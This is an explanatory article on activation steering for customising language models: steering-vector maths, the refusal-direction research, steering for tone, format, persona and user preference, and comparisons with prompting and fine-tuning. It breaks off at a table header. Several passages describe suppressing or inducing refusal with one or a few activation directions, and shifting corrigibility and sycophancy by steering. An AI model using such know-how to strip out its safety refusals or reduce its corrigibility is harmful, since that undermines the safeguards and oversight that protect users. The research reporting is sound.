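# Activation steering for customising and deploying language models, beyond the control of refusal

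## What activation steering is and what the work on refusal showed

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it is running. As the model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or a piece of one). A developer steers the model by changing these activations partway through the computation, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. The model's output may then become more flattering, more cheerful, or more likely to decline a request. Steering doesn't change the weights, which are the parameters learned in training, so the model returns to its original behaviour as soon as the steering stops.

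Developers could already adapt a model by prompting, which changes the input text, or by fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering is a distinct form of adaptation, with effects that are local and easy to undo. Some of the clearest early results from steering concerned refusal, where a chat model declines certain requests. A company that wants its chatbot to write shorter answers, keep to a house style or hold a persona would like equally clear results, but how far it can expect them depends on how steering works and on what is specific to refusal.

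### The residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer builds up its activations by addition. It starts by looking up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that stands for that token regardless of context. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each one reads it, computes a contribution and adds that contribution back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If e is the embedding and o₁, o₂ and so on are the contributions of successive layers, the stream x after layer ℓ is

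x_ℓ = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the latest token into a score for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The residual stream of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, has 1,600 numbers per token. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives 3,584 at each of 28 layers for Qwen2.5 7B and 4,096 at each of 32 layers for Llama 2 7B. Researchers have done most of the experiments described here on models about the size of the Qwen and Llama models.

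Each layer passes information to later layers by adding to the stream, so a developer can influence those layers by adding to it too. If the developer adds a vector (a list of numbers of the right length) after layer 13, layer 14 receives it as if layer 13 had produced it. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, so one addition in the middle of the stack can influence every later layer and, through attention, later tokens. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs that later layers push disturbed activations back towards the regions that ordinary text occupies. That would explain why a steered model usually still writes coherent sentences despite the crude intervention.

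The usual explanation for why adding a vector can change something as meaningful as tone is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in the space of activations. If formality is a direction, then moving the activations along it should make the text more formal. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough to be useful, even if the hypothesis does not hold for every concept or layer. Part of their evidence is that steering has worked in many cases.

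### The basic recipe

To find the direction for a behaviour, the developer collects contrast pairs: two texts that differ in the target behaviour and in as little else as possible. The model reads both texts of each pair, and the developer records the activations at one chosen layer, often at the last token. That position is a natural choice because attention has by then gathered information from all the earlier text, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) points out. The developer then subtracts the activation without the behaviour (h⁻) from the activation with it (h⁺) and averages over all N pairs:

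v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

This average is the difference in means, and v is the steering vector. While the model generates an answer, the developer adds v to the residual stream h at the same layer, at each token, multiplied by a steering strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less of it.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model's activations have only three numbers and the target is a formal tone. There are three contrast pairs, each with the same content in a formal and a casual version.

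| Contrast pair | Formal (h⁺) | Casual (h⁻) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) | (3, −1, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Average | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 0, −1) |

The steering vector is (2, 0, −1). In the first two pairs, the middle number also differs between the versions, but in opposite directions, so the differences average to zero. They might have reflected word choice or some other accident of those texts. Researchers use many pairs because a single pair would leave such accidental differences in the vector.

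Suppose the model is writing an answer and the activation at the current token is (0, 3, 2). With α = 1, the steered activation is (2, 3, 1), which is closer to the formal examples. The middle number, which has nothing to do with formality, doesn't change. With α = −1, the steered activation is (−2, 3, 3), which is more casual than the original. With α = 4, it is (8, 3, −2). Its first number is twice the largest in any of the examples, so the remaining layers receive a list unlike any that the formal texts produced.

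The next token's activation might already be formal, say (4, 1, 1). With α = 1 it becomes (6, 1, 0), although it needed no steering. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as a major limitation of the basic formula, which adds the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. As a result, α alone does not fully determine how the model behaves.

### From activation addition to CAA

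The idea of moving a model along a meaningful direction is older than today's chatbots. Researchers had found directions in image generators that made faces smile, and in 2017 others found a single unit in a text model whose value they could fix to set the sentiment of the output. By 2022 researchers had steering vectors for language models with frozen weights, but finding each vector took a separate optimisation run.

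Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, removed the need for optimisation. Their method, activation addition, takes a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the activations of the second from those of the first at one layer, and adds the scaled result to the residual stream when the model reads a new prompt. Adding the love vector made GPT-2-XL continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of its usual insult. A wedding vector changed the topic rather than the sentiment. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering.

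A steering vector taken from a single pair of prompts also reflects incidental differences between them, and activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. This is the method described above, which they called CAA. They built each pair from a multiple-choice question with two options, using the same text twice and changing only the answer letter at the end, A or B, so that one answer matched the target behaviour. They read the activations at that letter and, when steering, added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

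They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), corrigibility (accepting changes that humans want to make to the system) and refusal. When asked whether people should eat only dessert, the 7-billion-parameter model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and recommended a balanced diet with it subtracted. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. In the same test for sycophancy, the probability changed much less, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Because the method and model were the same, these results suggest that the effect of steering depends a good deal on the behaviour.

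### What the refusal experiments found

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that, in the chat models tested, one direction in the activations largely controlled whether the model refused a request. This was a surprisingly simple result for a behaviour that developers had put much effort into training.

Later work found more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes multi-dimensional cones, sets of directions that all affect refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) defined refusal more broadly. They gathered 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or tends to decline, including harmful requests, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities, and computed a direction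 for each set. In the model Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

Adding any of these different directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. As it refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy, asked for missing context, or deflected more softly. So the 2024 result describes fairly well how to make a model refuse more often, but it describes less well how the model represents refusal. The differences in how the model refused are arguably more relevant to customisation, since they concern how an answer reads.

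### Why refusal may be an easy case

Refusals vary in tone, and some answers give partial help, but most answers either clearly refuse or clearly comply. Finlayson and colleagues found a similar split inside Llama 3 8B Instruct. Along the refusal direction, they identified two "basins", regions towards which the model's layers pull nearby activations, with compliant answers in one and refusals in the other. Pushing the activation at the first token of the response into the refusal basin was enough to make the model decline to say why the sky is blue. They present this as an illustrative case study of a single model, so it is limited evidence. They also found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek text, which suggests that some customisations, such as the output language, may resemble refusal in this respect.

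Tone and persona come in degrees, so someone who wants a slightly warmer assistant has to find the steering strength that produces that amount of warmth. Hitting a requested level is a research problem in itself. *Persona Dosing* (2026) describes a system that takes a description of a trait and a target score. The system needs a calibration stage after training to match the intervention to the score.

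Training is probably another part of the explanation. Developers train chat models to refuse, using data that look much like a set of contrast pairs. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) note in *Genesis Steering* that safety fine-tuning data often contain harmful requests paired with refusals alongside benign requests paired with helpful answers. In the open model Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, three safety datasets of this kind supply about 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts. So much contrastive training may well have left a clear refusal direction in the model. An off-the-shelf chat model has normally had no comparable training on one company's house style.

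*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of refusal with almost identical wording. The first is the ordinary response to a harmful request. The second comes from an instruction to refuse everything, so the model turns down even a question about nuclear fission and fusion. One direction was enough to reliably induce and suppress safety refusals while keeping the text coherent, but five were too few to do the same for the instructed refusals. If this result is right, the simplicity of the words "I can't help with that" cannot be the only reason safety refusals are easy to steer.

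Wang and colleagues used only two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built the directions for safety refusals by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, and the directions for the other kind by contrasting refusing with compliant answers to the same harmless request. Some of the gap may come from that difference. They leave style, persona and instruction following to future work.

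*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that refusals often open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that safety training changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer far more than for later ones. Refusal seems to be determined just as early in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), the activations at the first token of the reasoning already strongly encode whether the model will refuse, and this early signal closely matches the final response. If a steering vector pushes the opening words towards refusal, the rest of the answer therefore tends to follow.

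A persona or tone has to last through the whole answer, so the standard method adds the vector at every token. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that steering at every position limits how far they can move the activations before the quality of the text suffers. A company's policy raises a further difficulty because it usually applies to only some requests, while a vector that is always on affects the responses to all of them. One response is conditional steering, which first tests the activations to see whether a request calls for the vector.

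Finally, refusal is simple to score. A classifier can label each answer as a refusal or not, so researchers can compare hundreds of combinations of layer and strength with little effort. Personas and styles are harder to score. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) needed a separate rubric for each trait and a language model to grade every answer from 0 to 100, with further grades for coherence and relevance. Company policy is harder still. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which steers models that handle both images and text towards refusing chosen domains, reports that there are no standard benchmarks yet for explicit policies such as regulatory constraints.

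Refusal is easy to steer only with a suitable vector. In an early study, Panickssery and colleagues moved from multiple-choice questions to free-form answers on the 7-billion-parameter model and found that steering barely changed refusal. GPT-4 graded the answers on a ten-point scale, and the average refusal score was 4.62 without steering, 4.62 with the vector added and 4.60 with it subtracted. In the same three settings, the score for myopic reward, a preference for smaller benefits now over larger ones later, was 1.65, 4.38 and 0.20. The refusal vector was made from answer letters, so it may have captured the choice of a refusing option better than the act of refusing.

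Steering can also control graded behaviours. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with plain prompting of the same model. For personality traits, steering reached an average trait score of 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a disposition the model already has but struggles to supply the knowledge that a specific identity requires. Across all 50 behaviours, the steered answers were much less relevant to the question than the prompted ones, averaging 44.0 against roughly 80, so a high trait score does not by itself mean the model is a usable assistant.

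Raj tested steering on four models and concluded that it is not "a universal control knob", and that its usable range depends on the behaviour, the model, the layer and how much damage to other abilities a developer will accept. For customisation, the open question is which styles, personas and policies a developer can set by adding a vector, to the intended degree and for the whole of an answer, while the model still does its task.

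## Which customisations have been achieved, and for which deployments

Researchers have used activation steering to control most of the things a company might want to customise: a text's topic, tone, reading level, format and length, the model's character, its fit to individual users' preferences, and its performance on a task. Steering works best on properties that come in degrees, such as sentiment or length, and only over a moderate range of steering strengths. It does much worse when an answer has to meet an exact requirement. The interpretability company Goodfire has offered steering commercially, but the evidence below comes from research datasets, so the deployments described are potential uses of the results.

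### Topic, tone and reading level

A news app could use steering to offer a simpler version of a summary, and a research tool could shift its summaries towards the topic a reader follows. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested this kind of steering on thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. For each property, they computed a difference in means from 100 contrast pairs and tried steering strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 articles per setting. Automatic classifiers scored the summaries.

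Steering changed topic, sentiment and reading level across the datasets and model sizes. Toxicity, which safety training suppresses, barely changed until the steering strength reached about 2. The results below are for the smallest Llama model on news articles. The three middle columns show the unsteered model with prompts that discouraged the property, did not mention it or encouraged it. A lower reading score means simpler language, which was the goal of the encouraging prompt.

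| Property | α = −2 | α = −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading level | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering at a strength of 1 shifted sentiment about as much as prompting did, and at a strength of 2 it shifted sentiment far more. For reading level, the prompt asking for complex language moved the score further than steering did. Raising the steering strength from 1 to 2 made the summaries harder to read on average, but it also doubled the spread between them. Steering had its clearest advantage over prompting in small models like this one, while in the larger models the two were about equally strong.

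Strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially damaged the text in every model. The models first made up facts that suited the direction of steering, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. Steering degraded the text at lower strengths for some properties than for others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to the reference summaries held steady at sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but dropped substantially at toxicity strengths above 1. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly degraded smaller ones.

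In a news product, invented facts are arguably worse than repeated words, because a reader will notice the repetition but probably not a made-up detail that makes a story more cheerful. Braun and colleagues found that steering for sentiment was much more likely to produce invented facts than steering for reading level, so reading level looks like the safer control to offer.

Combining steering with a prompt that asked for the same property gave stronger control than either method alone. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a prompt moved average sentiment to about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. The combination therefore works at a strength low enough to leave the text largely intact. Its advantage shrank at higher strengths.

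### Format and length

A company may want its support chatbot to keep answers short, or may need answers in a format that other software can read. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built vectors for such requirements and tested them on Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B. Each contrast pair is the same request with and without an added instruction, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi and the same request with an instruction to answer in valid JSON, a structured data format. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt at the last input token, scaled to length 1, gives a direction u.

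For format, they did not use one fixed strength. At each token, they measured how far the activation h already lay along u and added only what was missing:

h′ = h + (z − h·u)u

Here h·u is the activation's current position along u, and z is the average position for inputs that contain the instruction. Unlike the basic recipe, the method adjusts how much of u it adds based on the current position. If z is 8 and the current position is 3, it adds 5 units of u. If the position is already 8, it adds nothing.

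The vectors were tested on 163 prompts with formatting instructions from IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed its instructions. When the instruction was removed from the prompt, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the instruction was left in, the models succeeded 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering noticeably improved the results of two of the four models.

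A 30% success rate is too low for software that needs valid JSON every time, and a written instruction works far better. Steering is more promising as a way to reinforce an instruction the model has already been given. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that it could counter models' tendency to follow instructions less closely as an answer gets longer. Later work has used a trained steering adapter to adjust how closely a model follows an instruction.

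Two failures help to explain what a steering vector can capture. Some IFEval prompts require the answer to end with a specified sentence, which differs from prompt to prompt. Steering was unreliable here, probably because averaging over many such prompts keeps the general idea of a closing sentence but loses the particular words. The second failure was that a vector made from instructions to avoid a word raised the probability of that word, presumably because the instructions contain it. Subtracting a vector for including the word solved this problem. Twenty example prompts were enough to make a vector for a word, so a company could use this method to discourage the use of a discontinued product name, for instance.

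Length gave better results. Stolfo and colleagues made a single conciseness vector from instructions such as "The answer should be brief" and varied its strength. When they asked Phi-3 for a film plot involving a dream, a fist fight and a superpower, the answers shrank as follows:

| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

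The vector shortens answers, but not to a particular number of words. On 200 requests with a maximum of one to five sentences, applying it at a strength of 20 also made the model keep to the limit more often for each of the five limits.

GPT-4o graded how well the answers dealt with the original request, and it gave slightly lower scores to most of the format-steered answers. Steering without a written instruction lowered the scores about as much as adding the instruction to the prompt did. In a few cases the steered model produced nonsense or repeated itself. The vectors also transferred between versions of a model. A format vector from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B steered the base version, which has had no instruction training, better than the base version's own vector did.

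### Character

Companion apps, game characters and branded assistants need a consistent personality. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their main practical advantage is that an automated procedure extracts the vector from a developer's plain-language description of the trait. The developer can then vary the strength of the trait, for example from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery in the case of sycophancy. Developers can also use the vector to monitor the trait, by measuring how far the model's activations lie along it without changing them.

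Much of the research has focused on traits that a company would want to prevent, such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also includes two personas that a product might use. One is passionate and uses vivid language to inspire action, which might suit a coaching app. The other is a "loser" who lacks confidence and gives up easily, and could be a character in a game.

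A model can express the same trait in different ways. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the evil and sycophantic vectors through a model's initial training and classified the behaviour they produced. For evil, it used four categories from psychology: harm as a means to an end, sadism, attacks on someone who has challenged the speaker, and harm justified by moral ideals. The steered model rarely showed the last two. When steered towards sycophancy, it rarely used emotional validation. Vectors from different stages of training also pointed in somewhat different directions and produced noticeably different versions of the same trait. A company that asks for a "warm" model could therefore get effusive praise when it wanted patience, and a high score for warmth might not reveal the difference.

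Bas and Novak still provide the clearest figures for ordinary personality traits. Steering roughly matched prompting on these traits, but it made responses less relevant across the full set of behaviours they tested. Questionnaires, another way to measure persona, would not reveal that loss. The evidence so far supports using a vector to adjust the intensity of a trait and relying on something else to keep the assistant useful.

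### Individual users

Personalisation is harder because the developer usually has only a user's past requests and the responses that went with them, not a description of what the user wants. This record may be short or inconsistent. One user in the data used in *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a reflective first-person headline for an essay about parenthood, an informative one for a piece on a documentary, and an uplifting one for a story about earthquake volunteers. A single vector for this user would blend all three styles.

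Their system, FleetPilot, stores separate directions for each past interaction and picks the relevant ones when a new request arrives. To build them, it takes a past request and the recorded response and puts both through the model twice. In the first pass, the prompt also contains related items from the user's own history. In the second, those items come from other users. The model does not write anything in either pass. It reads the same recorded response both times, and FleetPilot averages the activations over the tokens of that response and subtracts:

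d = (average with the user's own history) − (average with other users' history)

The request and the response are identical in both cases, so any difference must come from the surrounding history. Comparing two different responses would mix the user's preferences with every other difference between the texts. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may still reflect the length or subject of the history, so d is not a pure measure of preference.

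FleetPilot computes d at two points within a layer, in the residual stream just after attention and in the feedforward output. It stores both vectors with a numerical summary of the text they came from. When a new request arrives, the system finds the past interactions whose summaries match it best, averages their vectors separately for each point, and adds each average at the corresponding point. A request for a headline about a film could then draw mainly on the user's earlier film headlines. The prompt still includes relevant items from the user's history as text.

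Du and colleagues tested FleetPilot on three tasks, with 200 users per task. The tasks were writing headlines, writing abstracts of scientific papers, and choosing a web function, such as product search, to match a user's request. For headlines and abstracts, the table shows ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words the output shares with the text the user wrote. For web functions, it shows accuracy. Every method except the first had the user's history in the prompt, and the prompting and persona vector rows show results from the best setting for each task.

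| Method | Headlines | Abstracts | Web functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.143 | 0.350 | 0.602 |
| History in the prompt | 0.167 | 0.377 | 0.842 |
| Fine-tuning for each user | 0.178 | 0.385 | 0.839 |
| Persona vectors | 0.171 | 0.395 | 0.846 |
| FleetPilot | 0.182 | 0.399 | 0.857 |

FleetPilot came first in all three tasks, but on web functions the history in the prompt raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and steering added only about 1.5 more. A simpler version that steered only after attention scored slightly higher than the full version, at 0.859. On headlines, steering accounted for a larger share of the gain. ROUGE-1 measures resemblance to one existing text, so it only roughly indicates whether the user would prefer the result.

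The case for steering is stronger for new users, who have little history. When Du and colleagues kept only about six past interactions per user, FleetPilot scored 0.392 on abstracts, against 0.376 for fine-tuning separate weights for each user. Persona vectors scored 0.391, so the advantage seems to come from steering in general more than from FleetPilot's particular design.

FleetPilot's overhead was modest. It needed less than 1 megabyte of storage per user, compared with about 18 megabytes for a set of fine-tuned weights, and it can accommodate a new preference by adding vectors, without retraining. Running time rose by about 6% for abstracts and 15% to 16% for the other tasks. However, the user's history stays in the prompt, so personal records must still be sent to the model.

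### Task performance

Steering can also improve a model's performance when a recurring fault limits it. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, often gets stuck repeating the same lines of its chain of thought. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. For a company running a small model on a phone or a cheap server, each loop wastes time and computation and usually yields no answer.

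In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make this model better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%, and the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a sign that language models can directly read and write neural network weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering whose strength depends on the context.

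In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version that goes round in circles. It then subtracted the productive mean from the looping mean and scaled the result to length 1 to get a loop direction v.

Astra then edited the feedforward parts of layers 15 and 19. The feedforward part of a layer holds a fixed set of vectors, w₁, w₂ and so on, and at each token it adds a mixture of them to the residual stream. Internal activations a₁, a₂ and so on determine how much of each vector goes in. Some of these vectors point partly along the loop direction, by an amount v·w. In each layer, Astra chose the 64 vectors that contributed most to looping and changed them as follows:

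w′ = w − 6(v·w)v

A vector that used to push the model 1 unit towards looping now pushes it 5 units away. For the residual stream h, the total effect of the edit at one layer is

h′ = h + αv, where α = −6 Σ aⱼ(v·wⱼ)

with the sum running over the 64 edited vectors. This is the basic steering formula, except that the layer computes a new α at every token. The push is strong when the vectors that promote looping are active and weak when they are not. In practical terms the edit still differs from ordinary steering, because it changes the weights and stays in force until someone restores them.

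The direction of the edit mattered. On practice problems, the unedited model scored about 9%, an edit along a random direction scored 12.5%, and Astra's final settings scored 55%. Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved the edit further by training the part that sets α. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the model's own reasoning. Barry used another way of choosing which vectors to edit and saw a smaller difference. The invented texts scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 47.8% for the model's own reasoning, which had a slight advantage on IFEval.

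Even adding a constant vector can stop the loops. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned a tiny fraction of the same model's weights and raised its MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The training changed mainly parts of the first three layers that have almost the same value at every token, so an edit confined to those parts amounts to adding a constant vector. Syed matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those parts by adding three fixed vectors without changing the weights.

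A developer might not need any of these methods. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that, in an independent re-run, the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with its thinking mode off, which is the default. Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget of test passes. With a budget of 25 passes instead of 50, its edit reached just 14.1%.

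### What steering cannot supply

Astra's method barely helped Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, raising its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Maier concludes that the edit removes an obstacle and does not add mathematical ability, and Takehi and colleagues accept this conclusion. The work on character fits this pattern. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that persona vectors change most early in pretraining, so the basis for a trait exists long before a developer uses it. Bas and Novak's poor results with public figures also fit the pattern.

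None of these experiments tried to teach a model new facts, so the evidence is indirect, but there is good reason to expect steering to do this badly. A company's price list may contain hundreds of prices, each relevant only to answers about one product. A fixed vector pushes every answer in the same direction. It may make the model more inclined to quote prices, but it doesn't supply the right price, and the invented details in Braun and colleagues' summaries suggest that the model could make one up. Even FleetPilot, which can choose different vectors for different requests, relies on text in the prompt for explicit information about the user. Developers whose deployments depend on current prices or policies need to put them in the prompt or train them into the weights, and can use steering to control how the model presents them.

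| Deployment case | Target | Evidence | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| News or research summaries adjusted to the reader | Topic, sentiment, reading level | Braun and colleagues: control over all three; serious damage to the text beyond a strength of 2 | Llama 3 70B |
| Answers in a required format | JSON, letter case, language and similar rules | Stolfo and colleagues: about 10% to 30% success without a written instruction; improvement in two of four models with one | Gemma 2 9B |
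| Shorter answers in a chatbot | Conciseness | Stolfo and colleagues: from 324 words to 23 in one example; better compliance with sentence limits | Gemma 2 9B |
| Companion, game character or branded assistant | Personality traits | Bas and Novak: traits about as strong as with prompting; less relevant answers across all behaviours | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Assistant that adapts to each user | Preferences inferred from history | Du and colleagues: small gains over history in the prompt; useful with about six past interactions | Unnamed model with 4,096 numbers per activation |
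| Small reasoning model on cheap hardware | Fewer reasoning loops | Takehi and colleagues: 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, through a weight edit equivalent to steering | Qwen3.5-0.8B |

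## When to steer instead of prompting or fine-tuning

A developer who wants shorter answers or a warmer tone can ask for them in the prompt, fine-tune the weights, steer the activations, or change the model's next-token probabilities. On the main benchmark that compares these options, prompting came first and simple steering vectors did badly. But the ranking depends a lot on what the developer wants to control and how the steering method was built.

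### Four ways to customise a model

A prompt is ordinary text, so it works even when a company can reach a model only through a provider's text interface. But it adds tokens to every request. The prompts in the *AxBench*-style experiments of *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) averaged 93 tokens.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computation and can damage the model's other abilities. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper version. It freezes the original weight matrix W and learns a correction, the product of two much smaller matrices:

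W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the developer trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The 8 is called the rank. The developer can store the correction separately and remove it later, or merge it into W so that it adds no running time.

LoRA can work much like steering. With a rank of 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the layer outputs Wx + (a·x)b. If that output goes into the residual stream, LoRA adds a fixed direction b with a strength that varies by token, much like the weight edit that stopped Qwen's loops. One practical difference is the data they need. In the experiments of *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning learned from complete answers, token by token, while extracting a steering vector required only prompt-level labels.

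A developer can also change the output probabilities without modifying the weights or activations. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) did this with word statistics. Using texts labelled for a property, such as reading level, they scored each token by how much more common it was in texts with the property than in texts without it. At each step of generation, they took the model's most likely candidate tokens, picked those with the highest scores, and added a constant δ to their logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. With δ = 1.5, the best value for reading level, a favoured token becomes about 4.5 times as likely relative to tokens that were not boosted (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5).

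When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote texts for one of three reading levels, this method reached the right level 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for a prompt. However, An and colleagues used the base version of the model, which isn't trained to follow instructions, so the prompt was at a disadvantage. The method also seems best suited to properties that show in word choice.

Classifier-free guidance is a more general way to change the probabilities. The model computes the probability of each next token twice, once without the written instruction (p₀) and once with it (p₁), and combines the two at a chosen level γ:

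p ∝ p₀^(1−γ) × p₁^γ

Setting γ to 1 is the same as ordinary prompting. If "thy" is a tenth as likely as "your" without an instruction to write like Shakespeare, and twice as likely with it, then "thy" is about 0.45 times as likely as "your" at γ = 0.5 and 40 times as likely at γ = 2. This gives fine control, but the model has to run twice for every token. In tests reported in *DIAL* (2026), a server using guidance produced 41% to 86% of its normal output, and lost more when it handled many requests at once.

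| | Prompt | LoRA | Steering vector | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None, or a few examples | Complete example answers | Contrast pairs or labelled texts | Labelled texts for word statistics; none for guidance |
| Extra cost per request | More input tokens | None once merged | One small addition per token | A table lookup, or a second run of the model for guidance |
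| Fineness of control | Depends on wording | Mostly fixed by the training | Continuous strength with uneven effects | Continuous strength |
| How to reverse it | Delete the text | Remove the correction | Set the strength to 0 | Stop changing the probabilities |
| Access required | Text interface | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Activations during generation | Probabilities during generation |

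### The AxBench results

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The study used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers of each, and sampled 500 concepts for each layer.

The concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to approximate a model's activations as a combination of a few features, out of many thousands. Each feature has a direction that a developer can use as a steering vector, and often a readable label written by a language model. SAEs find these directions without labelled examples, so they seemed likely to provide a large supply of ready-made steering vectors.

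Wu and colleagues gave the methods that needed training data up to 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction for each concept and placed it before the user's request.

For each concept, the model then answered ten general requests in up to 128 tokens. A language model judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it related to the request (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

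score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question scores 2, 0 and 2, so it gets 0 overall, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues used half of the requests to choose the best of 14 strengths for each concept, and reported results on the other half.

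| Method | What it changes or adds | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
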